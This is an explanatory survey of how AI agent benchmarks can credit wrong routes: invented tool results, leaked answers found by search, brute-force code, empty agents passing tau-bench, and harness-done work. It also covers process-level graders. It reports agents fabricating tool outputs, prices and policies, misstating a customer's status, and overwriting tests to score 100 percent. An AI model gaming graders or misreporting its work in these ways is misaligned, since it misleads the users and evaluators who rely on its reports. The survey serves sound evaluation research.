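On a benchmark with guessable answers, the same behaviour should raise the score. This is an inference from how the grading works, not something that these experiments measured. Suppose that a tool fails beyond repair in a share $u$ of runs, and that an invented answer has a probability $p$ of being right. An agent that always reports the failure earns nothing on those runs. An agent that always invents an answer adds

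$$u \cdot p$$

to its overall score. For multiple-choice questions with five options, a blind guess has $p = 0.2$, so if tools failed in 10 percent of runs, inventing answers would add 2 points. On familiar public questions, $p$ could be much higher, because the model may half remember the answer.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows that a weak grader can reward invented tool results on a large scale. Gurram re-scored runs in which older models had simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4 percent under a simple text-matching rule but 5.6 percent under a program that checked the tools called, their arguments and the values in the answer. The model had executed no tool in 94 percent of these runs, and in about half of them it claimed results or actions that no tool call supported.

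However, the text-matching rule was much weaker than ordinary final-answer grading. Its reference texts only described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", without giving the correct temperature. A grader with the right temperature would have rejected most invented ones. The harness also contributed to the missing calls, because it ended a run as soon as the model wrote a final answer, even if the same message contained a tool call that had not yet run.

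### How many correct runs contain an unrecovered failure?

To know how much tool failures matter for a benchmark score, one would want the share of correct runs in which a tool failed and the agent never recovered. No benchmark analysis from 2026 seems to report this figure. The closest published figures measure other things:

| Source | Share of correct runs (%) | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
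| Bai and colleagues | 34.5 | The last piece of code failed |
| Feng and colleagues | Close to 0 | The last piece of code failed |
| *StateMirror* | 32.3 | At least one hallucinated call, whether or not the agent recovered |
| Gurram | About 16 | The answer passed, but the tools or arguments did not |

The first two figures come closest, but they describe small mathematics models from 2025 and differ too much for either to be a good guide to other agents. Gurram's figure is calculated from 1,040 runs, of which an answer-only check accepted 49.4 percent and the full check accepted 41.5 percent. It includes runs in which no tool failed but the agent called the wrong tool or used the wrong arguments. Kaynar and colleagues' 45.6 percent doesn't help either, because it combines successful retries, valid workarounds and any lucky guesses.

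Counting unrecovered failures is also harder than counting errors. Someone has to decide whether a later call supplied the information the failed call was meant to get, and whether the answer needed it. If the failed call was redundant, the agent may have good reason not to repeat it. A count of correct answers with unrecovered failures would therefore include some that were still well supported.

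## When is a correct answer reached by a route the benchmark did not intend?

Even when every tool works, an agent can reach a correct answer by a route the benchmark's designers did not intend. A search agent may find a web page that contains the test question and its answer. On a problem meant to test mathematical reasoning, a model with Python may try numbers until some fit. On some customer-service tasks, an agent can pass without doing anything. A final-answer grader marks all of these runs correct.

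### Finding the test on the web

An agent that searches the web for the answer to a benchmark question may find a copy of the benchmark itself, a problem researchers call search-time contamination. *Search time Contamination*, a 2025 paper, counts a search result as contaminated if it contains clues to the answer "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". Under this definition, a textbook that happens to give the answer is a legitimate source.

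Wang and colleagues distinguish three grades of leak and detect each one differently:

- In benchmark metadata leakage, a search returns a web address that suggests benchmark material, such as a dataset-hosting or exam-preparation site. A program compares each address with a list of patterns.
- In question-context leakage, the agent opens a page that contains the wording of the question, or the passage behind it, but not the answer. A program finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the length of the question.
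- In explicit answer leakage, the page contains both the question and its answer. An LLM judge decides this, and its instructions rule out pages with a merely similar question and pages from which the agent would still have to work out the answer.

The first grade is only a weak sign of trouble, because its patterns include all of GitHub and any address containing the word "question", "test" or "quiz", so harmless pages can trigger it. The judge for explicit leaks is more reliable. On 160 questions labeled by humans, it raised no false alarms and found 83.3 percent of the leaks.

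Wang and colleagues mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba whose full traces they could read. They gave it 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks, one of which was a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often the agent came across an explicit answer, and its accuracy in percent:

| Benchmark | Questions | Explicit leaks | Accuracy overall | Accuracy after an explicit leak | Accuracy with no suspicious address |
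|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 91.3 | 97.1 | 92.8 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 | 94.9 | 97.6 | 94.2 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 87.3 | 94.9 | 90.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 40.6 | 73.9 | 37.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 149 | 3 | 24.8 | 100.0 | 20.8 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 76.2 | 88.9 | 74.4 |

Explicit leaks affected about 9 percent of the questions, but most of those questions were in MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Exam-preparation sites and forums often republish such questions.

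The paper reports that accuracy after an explicit leak is over 95 percent regardless of difficulty, but it was 73.9 percent on MedXpertQA, the hardest of the large benchmarks. An agent can misread a leaked answer, for example when a website lists the options in a different order from the benchmark, which sometimes misled the agent for a turn or two.

Wang and colleagues also checked the agent's working answer just before and after each leak. On MedQA, it was correct in 7.7 percent of cases before an explicit leak and 89.7 percent after. The difference exaggerates the leak's effect because they counted a missing working answer as wrong, so part of the increase comes from the agent going from no answer to some answer.

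They also used a Cox model, a method from medical statistics for studying how long it takes until something happens. Here the event is the agent's first correct answer, and its chance of happening at turn $t$, if it has not happened already, is

$$h(t) = h_0(t) \cdot r_1^{x_1(t)} \cdot r_2^{x_2(t)} \cdot r_3^{x_3(t)}.$$

The chance without any leak is $h_0(t)$. Each $x$ switches from 0 to 1 once the agent has met that grade of leak, and the chance is then multiplied by the matching $r$. Explicit leaks, which showed the agent the answer, raised the chance by a factor that ranged from 2.2 on Medbullets to 8.9 on Humanity's Last Exam. For suspicious addresses in search results, the factor was below 1 on five of the six benchmarks, meaning the chance fell.

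### How much do leaks raise a score?

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4 percent. The figure seems to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8 percent overall and 20.8 percent on the questions for which it saw no suspicious address. The difference measures inflation only if the two groups of questions are equally hard, an assumption they state.

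This assumption is doubtful. On MedMCQA, which had by far the most leaked answers, the same subtraction gives −2.9 points, which would imply that leaks lowered the score. More likely, the agent searched longer on hard questions and so came across more suspicious addresses.

The figure for Humanity's Last Exam also looks too high, because only three questions had an explicit leak. Even if the agent would have got all three wrong without the leaks, its score would have fallen by just 2.0 points. The rest of the gap comes from questions where the agent saw at most a suspicious address or the wording of the question, and the numbers are so small that this remainder could easily be due to chance.

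Explicit leaks allow a more direct estimate. If a share $\ell$ of the questions has a leaked answer, and the agent's accuracy on those questions is $A_\ell$ with the leak and would have been $A_0$ without it, the leaks raise the score by

$$\ell\,(A_\ell - A_0).$$

For MedMCQA, $\ell$ is 24.3 percent and $A_\ell$ is 94.9 percent, but $A_0$ is unknown. If $A_0$ equals the agent's accuracy on the other MedMCQA questions, about 85 percent, the leaks added 2.5 points. If it equals the agent's accuracy on the whole benchmark with web search switched off, 72.5 percent, the leaks added 5.4 points. So the 4 percent figure may be too high for the benchmark it came from and too low for MedMCQA.

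A leaked answer, like a tool call, can be redundant. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer. But it scored 99 percent with web search and 97 percent without, so the leaks can't have added much to its score.

Restricting an agent to reputable sources doesn't necessarily prevent leaks, because those sources may include the material from which the benchmark came. Valyu, a commercial agent that searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions. But on 100 questions that researchers had built from PubMed articles, the paper reports leaks for 65 questions in one place and 78 percent in another.

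Leaks also affect frontier models on benchmarks outside medicine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 11 unintended solutions involving leaked material in a run on BrowseComp's 1,266 problems. Anthropic reran those 11 problems with the leaks removed.

### Computing instead of reasoning

Leaked answers come from pages that should not have been available, whereas a Python tool is deliberately included in the harness so that the model can compute. The dispute over the Python tool is about how much of the work the code should do.

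*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) argues that models with a code interpreter often let the code's output replace mathematical reasoning, which the paper calls "tool-induced myopia". This includes checking many examples instead of proving a general statement, and stopping as soon as the code returns a plausible number. Using code for an exact calculation doesn't count, as long as the model also gives the necessary derivation.

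The researchers collected 1,679 competition problems for which an LLM judge considered Python helpful but not sufficient. When two of them labelled a sample by hand, both agreed with the judge on 76.2 percent of the problems it had selected. The researchers then tested seven models on 1,000 of the problems, with and without Python.

Apart from accuracy, the main measure was the miss rate, the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution leaves out:

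$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{|\text{missing steps}|}{|\text{reference steps}|}.$$

GPT-5 also acted as a judge and chose the solution with fewer errors from each pair, one written with code and one without. Both measures covered only problems that the model had answered correctly. These are the results in percent:

| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Miss rate without code | Miss rate with code | Judge preferred the solution with code |
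|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 45.7 | 49.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 48.1 | 49.9 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 45.5 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 40.9 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 58.6 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 46.2 | 48.8 | 47.6 |

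On average, code raised accuracy by 5.5 points and the miss rate by 2.6 points. The miss rate rose for all seven models, so the increase is probably not due to chance, but it is small. The measure also penalises valid solutions that take different steps from the reference, which may be why models missed nearly half the steps even without code. If code lets a model solve harder problems, its correct answers may also include more problems with long reference solutions.

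The exceptions are Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini. The judge preferred their solutions with code, though only narrowly for o4-mini. These two models also gained the most accuracy from code, 12.5 and 19.3 points respectively. Claude used code on 99.8 percent of the problems, more than any other model. These results fit poorly with the paper's argument that more tool use means worse reasoning.

For most models, however, the judge preferred the code-free solution more often when the model had made more tool calls. Harder problems probably lead to more calls and are also harder to justify in full, so the calls themselves may not be the cause.

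With code, models made fewer arithmetic errors but more unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions. The researchers then read 70 solutions that scored as most suspicious on their measures and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3 percent of them. Because they picked the worst-looking cases, the rate among ordinary correct solutions is presumably much lower.

### Is brute force a legitimate method?

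Many competition problems ask only for a number, and there seems to be no good reason why a model with Python should not compute it. In the clean run of the primes question, the code tests every number from 2 to 29. This is brute force, but it is also a complete proof because there are no other numbers to test.

A search that covers only some of the cases can find the correct answer without proving it. One of the competition problems asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a script that found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6, then wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". These are the only solutions, but a search up to some limit can't rule out others beyond it.

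One extra step would have turned the search into a proof. If the smallest number is $n$, the third pair's product is at most $(n+4)(n+5)$, and the other two products add up to at least $n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2)$. A solution therefore requires

$$n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2) \le (n+4)(n+5),$$

which simplifies to $(n-6)(n+3) \le 0$ and so fails for every $n$ above 6. The script only has to check six starting numbers. What Gemini's solution lacked was a reason to stop searching, and a grader that reads only the final answer can't tell whether the model had one.

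Gemini's brute-force answer deserves its mark on a benchmark that asks only for the answer, but that doesn't make the score a measure of mathematical reasoning. Outside a benchmark there is no reference answer, so a user who gets the same reply has less reason to trust it than one who also gets the inequality.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to treat code only as a source of hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred these solutions to GPT-4.1's ordinary solutions with code in 52.7 percent of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 percent. The instruction would therefore look harmful on a benchmark that graded only answers.

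### Credit for doing nothing

Some tasks in tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark that checks a company's database, are impossible on purpose. A customer might ask to change a ticket that the airline's policy says can't be changed. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, but an agent that never does anything also leaves it unchanged.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35 percent on the airline tasks, so it must have failed some that the empty agent passed, presumably by making changes it should have refused.

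The empty agent's score works like the guessing rate on a multiple-choice test. If an agent scores $S$ and an empty agent scores $d$, then at least $S - d$ comes from tasks the agent could not have passed by doing nothing. *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, lists an o4-mini agent at 56 percent. Since an empty agent scores 38 percent, at least 18 points of the o4-mini agent's score come from tasks that required some action. The other 38 points may include proper refusals, but we can't tell how many from the database.

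An agent could also pass some tau-bench tasks by printing the whole database. In 2 percent of the airline tasks and 3.6 percent of the retail tasks, the check looked for a piece of text from the database anywhere in the agent's reply.

Other benchmarks have problems like tau-bench's. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended ability or could not pass at all. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, an LLM judge accepted an empty reply when the reference answer was "N/A". On SWE-Lancer, which tests programming, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100 percent without solving any tasks. Zhu and colleagues advise developers to publish the score of an agent that does nothing alongside the scores of real agents.

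Several groups have since corrected tau-bench. *SABER* (2025) introduced tau-Bench Verified, which fixes errors and clarifies instructions. One flawed task told the agent to use "the credit card" of a customer who had several. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks reports known problems in 24 of the 50, and a second *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned version with the other 26. In 2026, the company Sierra incorporated many corrections into a new release, which its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes as having tighter evaluation criteria.

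These corrections mostly concern wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, and Sierra's announcement doesn't mention empty runs. Even when the answer key is correct, an agent that does nothing can pass a task if the right response is to refuse and the grader checks only the database. To exclude empty runs, the grader would also have to check that the agent had told the customer why it could not help.

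### When the harness does the work

A model can also get credit for work that the harness did. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent must download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. The standard harness itself retried failed downloads, fetched all the pages, removed the duplicates and submitted the records. As a result, Claude and another leading model, Kimi, both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

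Separately, the grader checked the format of the submission and the agent's own account of the run, but never compared the submitted records with the correct ones. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct records, and an empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648.

Zhang and colleagues then made the models do the work themselves and graded the records against the correct ones. The scores of eight models now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Correcting only the grader would not have helped, because under the old harness every model submitted the same records.

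### Do the rules or the claim make a route illegitimate?

If a route were illegitimate only when the agent broke a rule it was given, most of the runs in this section would count as legitimate. An agent allowed to search the web breaks no rule when a search leads it to an exam-preparation site. Gemini used an interpreter that the harness provided, and the models on ComtradeBench had no choice about what the harness did for them. Rule-breaking is still a sensible way to judge an agent's conduct, and some successful tau-bench runs do break the company's rules, as the next section describes.

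The alternative is to judge a route by the claim that people want to make with the score. Zhu and colleagues call a task valid when agents can solve it if and only if they have the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. On this view, a route is illegitimate if it lets an agent without that ability succeed, even if no rule forbids it.

The same run can then support one claim and not another. Finding a leaked answer is good evidence that an agent can find published exam answers, but poor evidence that it can reason about a new patient. Gemini's search shows that the model can use Python to get the answer to a competition problem, but not that it can prove the answer is complete. The empty agent's runs support the claim that it never makes a forbidden change, but don't show that it can answer customers.

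A practical test is whether the route would also work on a new question of the same kind. Copying a leaked answer fails on any question that is not on the web. Brute force works on any problem with few enough cases, so it is a real skill with known limits. Doing nothing works only on tasks that require no changes.

A weakness of this approach is that agent developers can choose the claim after seeing the scores. A company whose agent had found leaked answers could say that it only meant to test web search. Zhu and colleagues' checklist partly guards against this by asking benchmark developers to state which abilities they are testing and whether a score describes a model or a whole agent.

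Zhang and colleagues express a similar requirement as a formula. If $D_{\text{claimed}}$ is the set of decisions that a benchmark claims to test, and $D_{\text{model}}$ the set that the harness leaves to the model, the score can support a claim about the model only if

$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}.$$

When this fails, they see two remedies. The developers can let the model make the missing decisions, or they can report the score as a result for the model and harness together. The second remedy changes only the claim, and the same runs are acceptable evidence for the new one.

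For interpreting a score, the claim it is meant to support is a better test than the benchmark's rules, but the rules still matter for comparing agents. If one agent may open sites that host benchmark datasets and another may not, the gap between their scores doesn't show which is better at research. It makes sense to settle the claim first, then write rules that block routes that would undermine it. A benchmark of medical reasoning would then block access to copies of its questions, while a test of how well an assistant answers questions on the open web might reasonably allow it.

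## How do graders score the steps as well as the answer?

If a benchmark forbids certain ways of reaching an answer, its graders must be able to check how the agent reached it. Process-level grading scores the steps of a run as well as, or instead of, its answer. Researchers first studied it with models that solved mathematics problems step by step. With agents, a grader can compare the tool calls with a reference, judge the steps without a reference, or accept a success only if the run passes certain checks.

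### Feedback on steps and feedback on answers

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One version learned from whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer, while the other learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

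The two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, on 23.5 and 22.3 percent of the problems. But human raters found a wrong step in 19.8 percent of the correctly answered problems from the version trained on answers, and in 11.4 percent from the version trained on full solutions. These rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. Counting only errors both raters saw gives 7.9 and 4.8 percent, and counting errors either rater saw gives 31.7 and 18.0 percent.

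In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and gave the correct answer, 12.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that feedback on steps could also improve the answers. They trained reward models, which score solutions so that a program can pick the best one. One was trained only on whether each solution's final answer was correct, and another on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps. The step-trained model scores a solution by multiplying its probabilities that each step is correct, so a ten-step solution with a 95 percent chance at every step scores $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60.

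Each reward model then chose among many solutions to the same problem. The step-trained model picked a correct answer for 78.2 percent of 500 competition problems, clearly more than the answer-trained model. On recent school and competition exams, the step-trained model scored 72.9 percent and the answer-trained model 63.8 percent. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found little gain in accuracy because they used far less feedback on steps. Uesato and colleagues labelled the steps of 1,560 solutions, compared with 75,000 in the later study.

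Lightman and colleagues also trained small reward models on the same solutions with different labels. Labels from a final-answer check gave the worst results. Results improved when a large model trained on step-level labels judged whether each whole solution was correct. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which a final-answer check labels as good examples.

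Both studies used the feedback to train models or select solutions, not to grade agents. An agent's steps are in one way easier to grade than a mathematical argument, because many are tool calls that a program can compare or replay.

### Comparing the calls with a reference

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 5,670 requests and 1,228 tools in ten areas such as travel, finance and music. Each request has a reference set of tool calls. In "parallel" requests, the calls don't depend on each other, so their order doesn't matter. In "sequential" requests, each call needs information from the previous one.

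Let $R$ be the set of tools in the reference for a parallel request, and $P$ the set of tools the agent called. The two main scores are

$$\text{exact match} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P = R \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad \text{inclusion} = \frac{|P \cap R|}{|R|}.$$

Suppose a trip requires a flight search, a hotel search and a weather forecast, and the agent searches for flights, hotels and trains. Its inclusion, the share of required tools it called, is 2/3, and its exact match is 0. Extra calls don't lower inclusion, so an agent that called every available tool would score 1. Both measures compare only the names of the tools. A separate usage score compares the arguments, and an LLM judge marks the final answer.

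Each parallel request comes in a simple version, which states what the user wants, and a hard version, which only hints at it. These are the results for three models in percent:

| Model | Version | Exact match | Inclusion | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | Simple | 84.6 | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| Claude 4 | Hard | 44.5 | 66.8 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | Simple | 81.7 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
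| GPT-5 mini | Hard | 15.5 | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | Simple | 67.6 | 74.6 | 71.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | Hard | 13.5 | 55.4 | 24.6 |

If a model answers a share $A$ of requests correctly and matches the reference on a share $M$, at least $A - M$ of its runs are correct without a match. For GPT-5 mini on the hard requests, these make up at least 22.5 percent of runs, or 59 percent of correct answers. For Claude 4, they make up at least 7.2 percent of runs, or 14 percent of correct answers.

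Some of these runs are sound, since one harmless extra call is enough to prevent a match. In others, the agent may have answered from memory.

A run can also match the reference and still give a wrong answer, for example because the agent chose the right tools but used them badly. Graders therefore need to check the answer as well as the exact match. When Claude 4 worked in a loop, reading each tool result before deciding on the next call, its exact match rate on the hard requests rose from 44.5 to 46.3 percent, but its share of correct answers fell from 51.7 to 41.8 percent.

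*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as correct only if an LLM judge accepts the reply and also finds that the calls match the reference in tools, arguments and order. Its 580 scenarios include customer service, email and calendar tasks. The best combination of model and agent framework scored 74.8 percent. Among the stronger models, 52 to 57 percent of the failures were missing calls, which resemble the failures that ToolFailBench labels Tool-Skip.

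### Judging the evidence without a reference

Writing down every acceptable sequence of calls takes a lot of work and is often impossible. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, avoid this with a method called TRACE. After each call, TRACE stores the tool's name, the input and the output in an "evidence bank". An LLM judge then uses the bank to score three things.

The first score, efficiency, applies only to runs with a correct answer. The judge picks out the smallest set of stored evidence from which the answer follows. If $E_{\min}$ is that set and $E_n$ the whole bank, then

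$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{|E_{\min}|}{|E_n|}.$$

For example, suppose an agent is asked how many more primes there are below 40 than below 30. It counts the primes below 30 with Python and gets 10, counts those below 40 and gets 12, searches the web for a list of primes to check, and answers 2. The bank has three entries, but the two counts are enough to give the answer, so the efficiency is 2/3, or about 0.67.

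Without the web search, the efficiency would be 1. An agent that counted the primes between 30 and 40 in a single call would also score 1, even though it made half as many calls. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE doesn't find the shortest route and only looks for waste among the calls the agent made. Efficiency also doesn't show whether the model needed its tools. The run without the web search would score 1 even if the model could have answered from memory.

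TRACE also measures how often the agent's reasoning goes beyond its evidence. At each step, a judge decides whether the agent's stated reasoning follows from the evidence collected so far, and counts the step as a hallucination if it doesn't. A step that relies on knowledge from training also counts, even if that knowledge is correct. The rule is strict, but it makes sense for testing whether an answer came from the tools.

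The third score, adaptivity, covers what the agent does after a tool error. The next step passes if the agent acknowledges the error and tries a sensible alternative, and fails if it keeps calling the broken tool. Kim and colleagues tested this with four fake tools, such as "FastOCR", that always returned a message that they were unavailable. This tests only permanent failures, not temporary ones that a retry could fix.

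To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o insert wasted calls, ungrounded reasoning and responses to failed tools into correct runs from GTA, a benchmark of questions about images and other files. This produced 761 labelled traces. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, TRACE correctly judged 94.6 percent of steps for efficiency, 95.2 percent for hallucination and 99.6 percent for adaptivity. The same model reading the whole trace without an evidence bank scored 86.1, 89.7 and 98.8 percent. For small judges, the bank improved accuracy most on efficiency, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 55.7 to 70.5 percent.

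These tests were probably easier than real auditing. GPT-4o wrote the flaws, and Kim and colleagues kept only the traces that GPT-4o and two other models all rated valid, which would remove many unclear cases.

They then used TRACE to compare agents on GTA, averaging the scores of four judges. In this table, higher is better in every column, and "grounded steps" is the share of steps without a hallucination:

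| Agent | Answer accuracy (%) | Efficiency (%) | Grounded steps (%) | Adaptivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 97.8 | 80.6 |
| o3-mini | 52.6 | 93.8 | 99.4 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.0 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 79.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.5 | – | 99.9 | 0.0 |

The first three agents have almost the same accuracy, but o3-mini coped worse with unavailable tools. All four judges agreed that it adapted less well than GPT-4.1, although o3-mini's score seems to rest on only about 22 failed calls. The paper describes Qwen as more efficient than GPT-4.1, but two of the four judges ranked them the other way round, so this difference is too small to trust.

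Mistral-7B had the best score for grounded steps because it usually quit the task before it could fabricate anything. A step score can therefore reward an agent for doing almost nothing, just as tau-bench's database check can.

### Making success conditional on the steps

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, keep the benchmark's own verdict but withdraw it if the run fails a check. They applied this to the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, where GPT-4.1 played the customer. Their method compares what the agent read, what it said and what it did, and also compares its words and actions with the company's policy:

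| Check | What it compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | Tool results and the agent's statements | Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that an 11 pm flight left at 5 pm |
| Execution consistency | The agent's statements and its calls | GPT-5 got a customer's confirmation but never made the promised call |
| Policy faithfulness | The policy and what the agent said about it | Kimi invented a 48-hour window for free cancellation |
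| Policy compliance | The policy and the agent's actions | Mistral-Large-3 changed a flight's destination, which the policy forbids |

Two more checks ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions. GPT-5 acts as the judge for all six. If $V$ is tau-bench's verdict and each check $c_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the new verdict is

$$V' = V \cdot c_1 \cdot c_2 \cdot c_3 \cdot c_4 \cdot c_5 \cdot c_6,$$

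so one failed check turns a success into a failure. Cao and colleagues call a run with $V = 1$ and $V' = 0$ a "corrupt success".

In one such run, a customer with a regular membership claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up the account, and the tool returned "regular". GPT-5 then transferred the customer to a human representative, with a summary that began "Gold member". The benchmark gave full marks because the agent had looked up the customer and left the database unchanged.

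Each agent attempted every task four times. The last two columns of this table show the share of tasks on which all four runs succeeded, before and after the checks. All figures are in percent:

| Agent and domain | Successes | Successes that pass all checks | Share of successes that fail a check | All four runs succeed | All four succeed and pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79 | 58 | 27 | 58 | 24 |
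| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61 | 27 | 56 | 31 | 4 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68 | 16 | 76 | 46 | 3 |
| GPT-5, airline | 60 | 44 | 27 | 44 | 18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48 | 30 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40 | 9 | 78 | 18 | 2 |

Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes failed at least one check. GPT-5 stayed in first place, but Mistral and Kimi changed places in retail. Mistral had more successes, 68 percent against 61, but fewer that passed the checks, 16 percent against 27.

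The four-run figures fell especially far because one failed check in any of the four runs fails the task. If each of GPT-5's retail successes had independently had a 27 percent chance of failing the checks, about 17 percent of tasks would have passed all four times. The actual figure was 24 percent, which suggests that its violations were concentrated in certain tasks or were rarer on the tasks it reliably completed.

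Some of the successes were accidents caused by the simulated customer. In one airline task, the customer wanted to cancel a ticket that could not be cancelled. GPT-5 correctly refused, then offered a new flight for $186. The customer accepted in a message that also contained the marker that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 had no turn to book the flight. The database stayed unchanged, so the run passed.

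Cao and colleagues' execution check counted the missing booking against the agent, even though the simulator had caused it. The run would have failed the checks anyway, because GPT-5 had earlier tried to transfer a customer who had explicitly refused a transfer. But the example shows that a conditional score can penalize an agent for failures its environment caused.

### Separating tool use from company policy

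The range of 27 to 78 percent is too broad to estimate bad tool use, because an agent can call every tool correctly, report every result accurately, and still fail by describing the cancellation rules wrongly. Data faithfulness and execution consistency measure more directly whether the agent used its tools properly.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that had failed a check and counted the types of error, which makes a separate estimate possible. Because one run can contain several errors, the counts give a range for the number of runs with a data or execution error:

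| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful airline runs | About 120 | About 96 | About 80 |
| Successes that fail any check | 32 | 36 | 63 |
| Successes with a data or execution error | 7 to 9 | 8 or 9 | 27 to 41 |
| Share of all successes | 6 to 8% | 8 to 9% | 34 to 51% |

For GPT-5 and Kimi, fewer than one success in ten had an error of this kind, and most of their failed checks concerned policy. Mistral had serious problems with both, and often invented prices and flight details or miscalculated refunds. Its upper figure is somewhat too high because the simulator's end marker caused four of its execution errors.

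Policy errors and tool errors aren't perfectly separated. Skipping a check that the rules require counts as a policy error, and if the check needs a tool call, the agent has also misused its tools. The manual counts cover only the airline tasks, but they are still a better guide to tool use than the headline range, which mostly reflects how well these agents knew and followed an airline's or a shop's rules.

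### Finding the first call that could not work

A run can pass all of these checks after several invalid calls if the agent repairs them and reports the result honestly. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a run gets before its first invalid call and whether it succeeds afterwards. None of the three designs above includes these measurements.

Their program replays the agent's calls in order. A call is valid if the tool exists, the arguments have the right format, any values it refers to are available, the necessary conditions hold, and the benchmark's software accepts the call. The program needs no LLM judge or reference sequence. If the first invalid call is number $k$ out of $T$, the run scores $(k-1)/T$, the share of calls that came before it. A run of five calls whose third is invalid scores 0.4, even if the last two work.

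For example, an agent may try to delete a contact by giving a phone number where the tool requires the contact's internal identifier. The tool rejects the call. The agent then searches for the contact, gets the identifier and deletes the right entry. A final-state grader and the benchmark's success measure both mark the run correct, but the replay also records that the first call failed.

Let $q$ be the share of runs with no invalid call, $s$ the success rate of those runs, and $r$ the success rate of the others. The overall success rate is

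$$P(\text{success}) = qs + (1 - q)r.$$

In an extreme case, an agent based on Llama-4 Maverick wrote a plan and followed it without checking it first. On 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, only 10 runs had no invalid call, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 succeeded. The formula gives an overall success rate of $0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.726 = 0.74$, but 93.2 percent of the successful runs included an invalid call.

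This figure reflects the planning method more than it reflects agents in general. When GPT-5.4 worked on the same tasks without a separate plan, 61 of its 200 runs contained an invalid call, and none of those 61 succeeded.

Agents can rank differently by task success than by whether their tool calls are valid. On ToolSandbox, which tests tools that read and change stored data, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 69 percent of tasks when it followed an unchecked plan and 63 percent when another model call checked the plan first, though the margins of error overlap. But only 48 percent of the runs with an unchecked plan had no invalid calls, compared with 94 percent of the runs with a checked plan. Checking the plan would be safer where a rejected call costs money or an early mistake is hard to undo.

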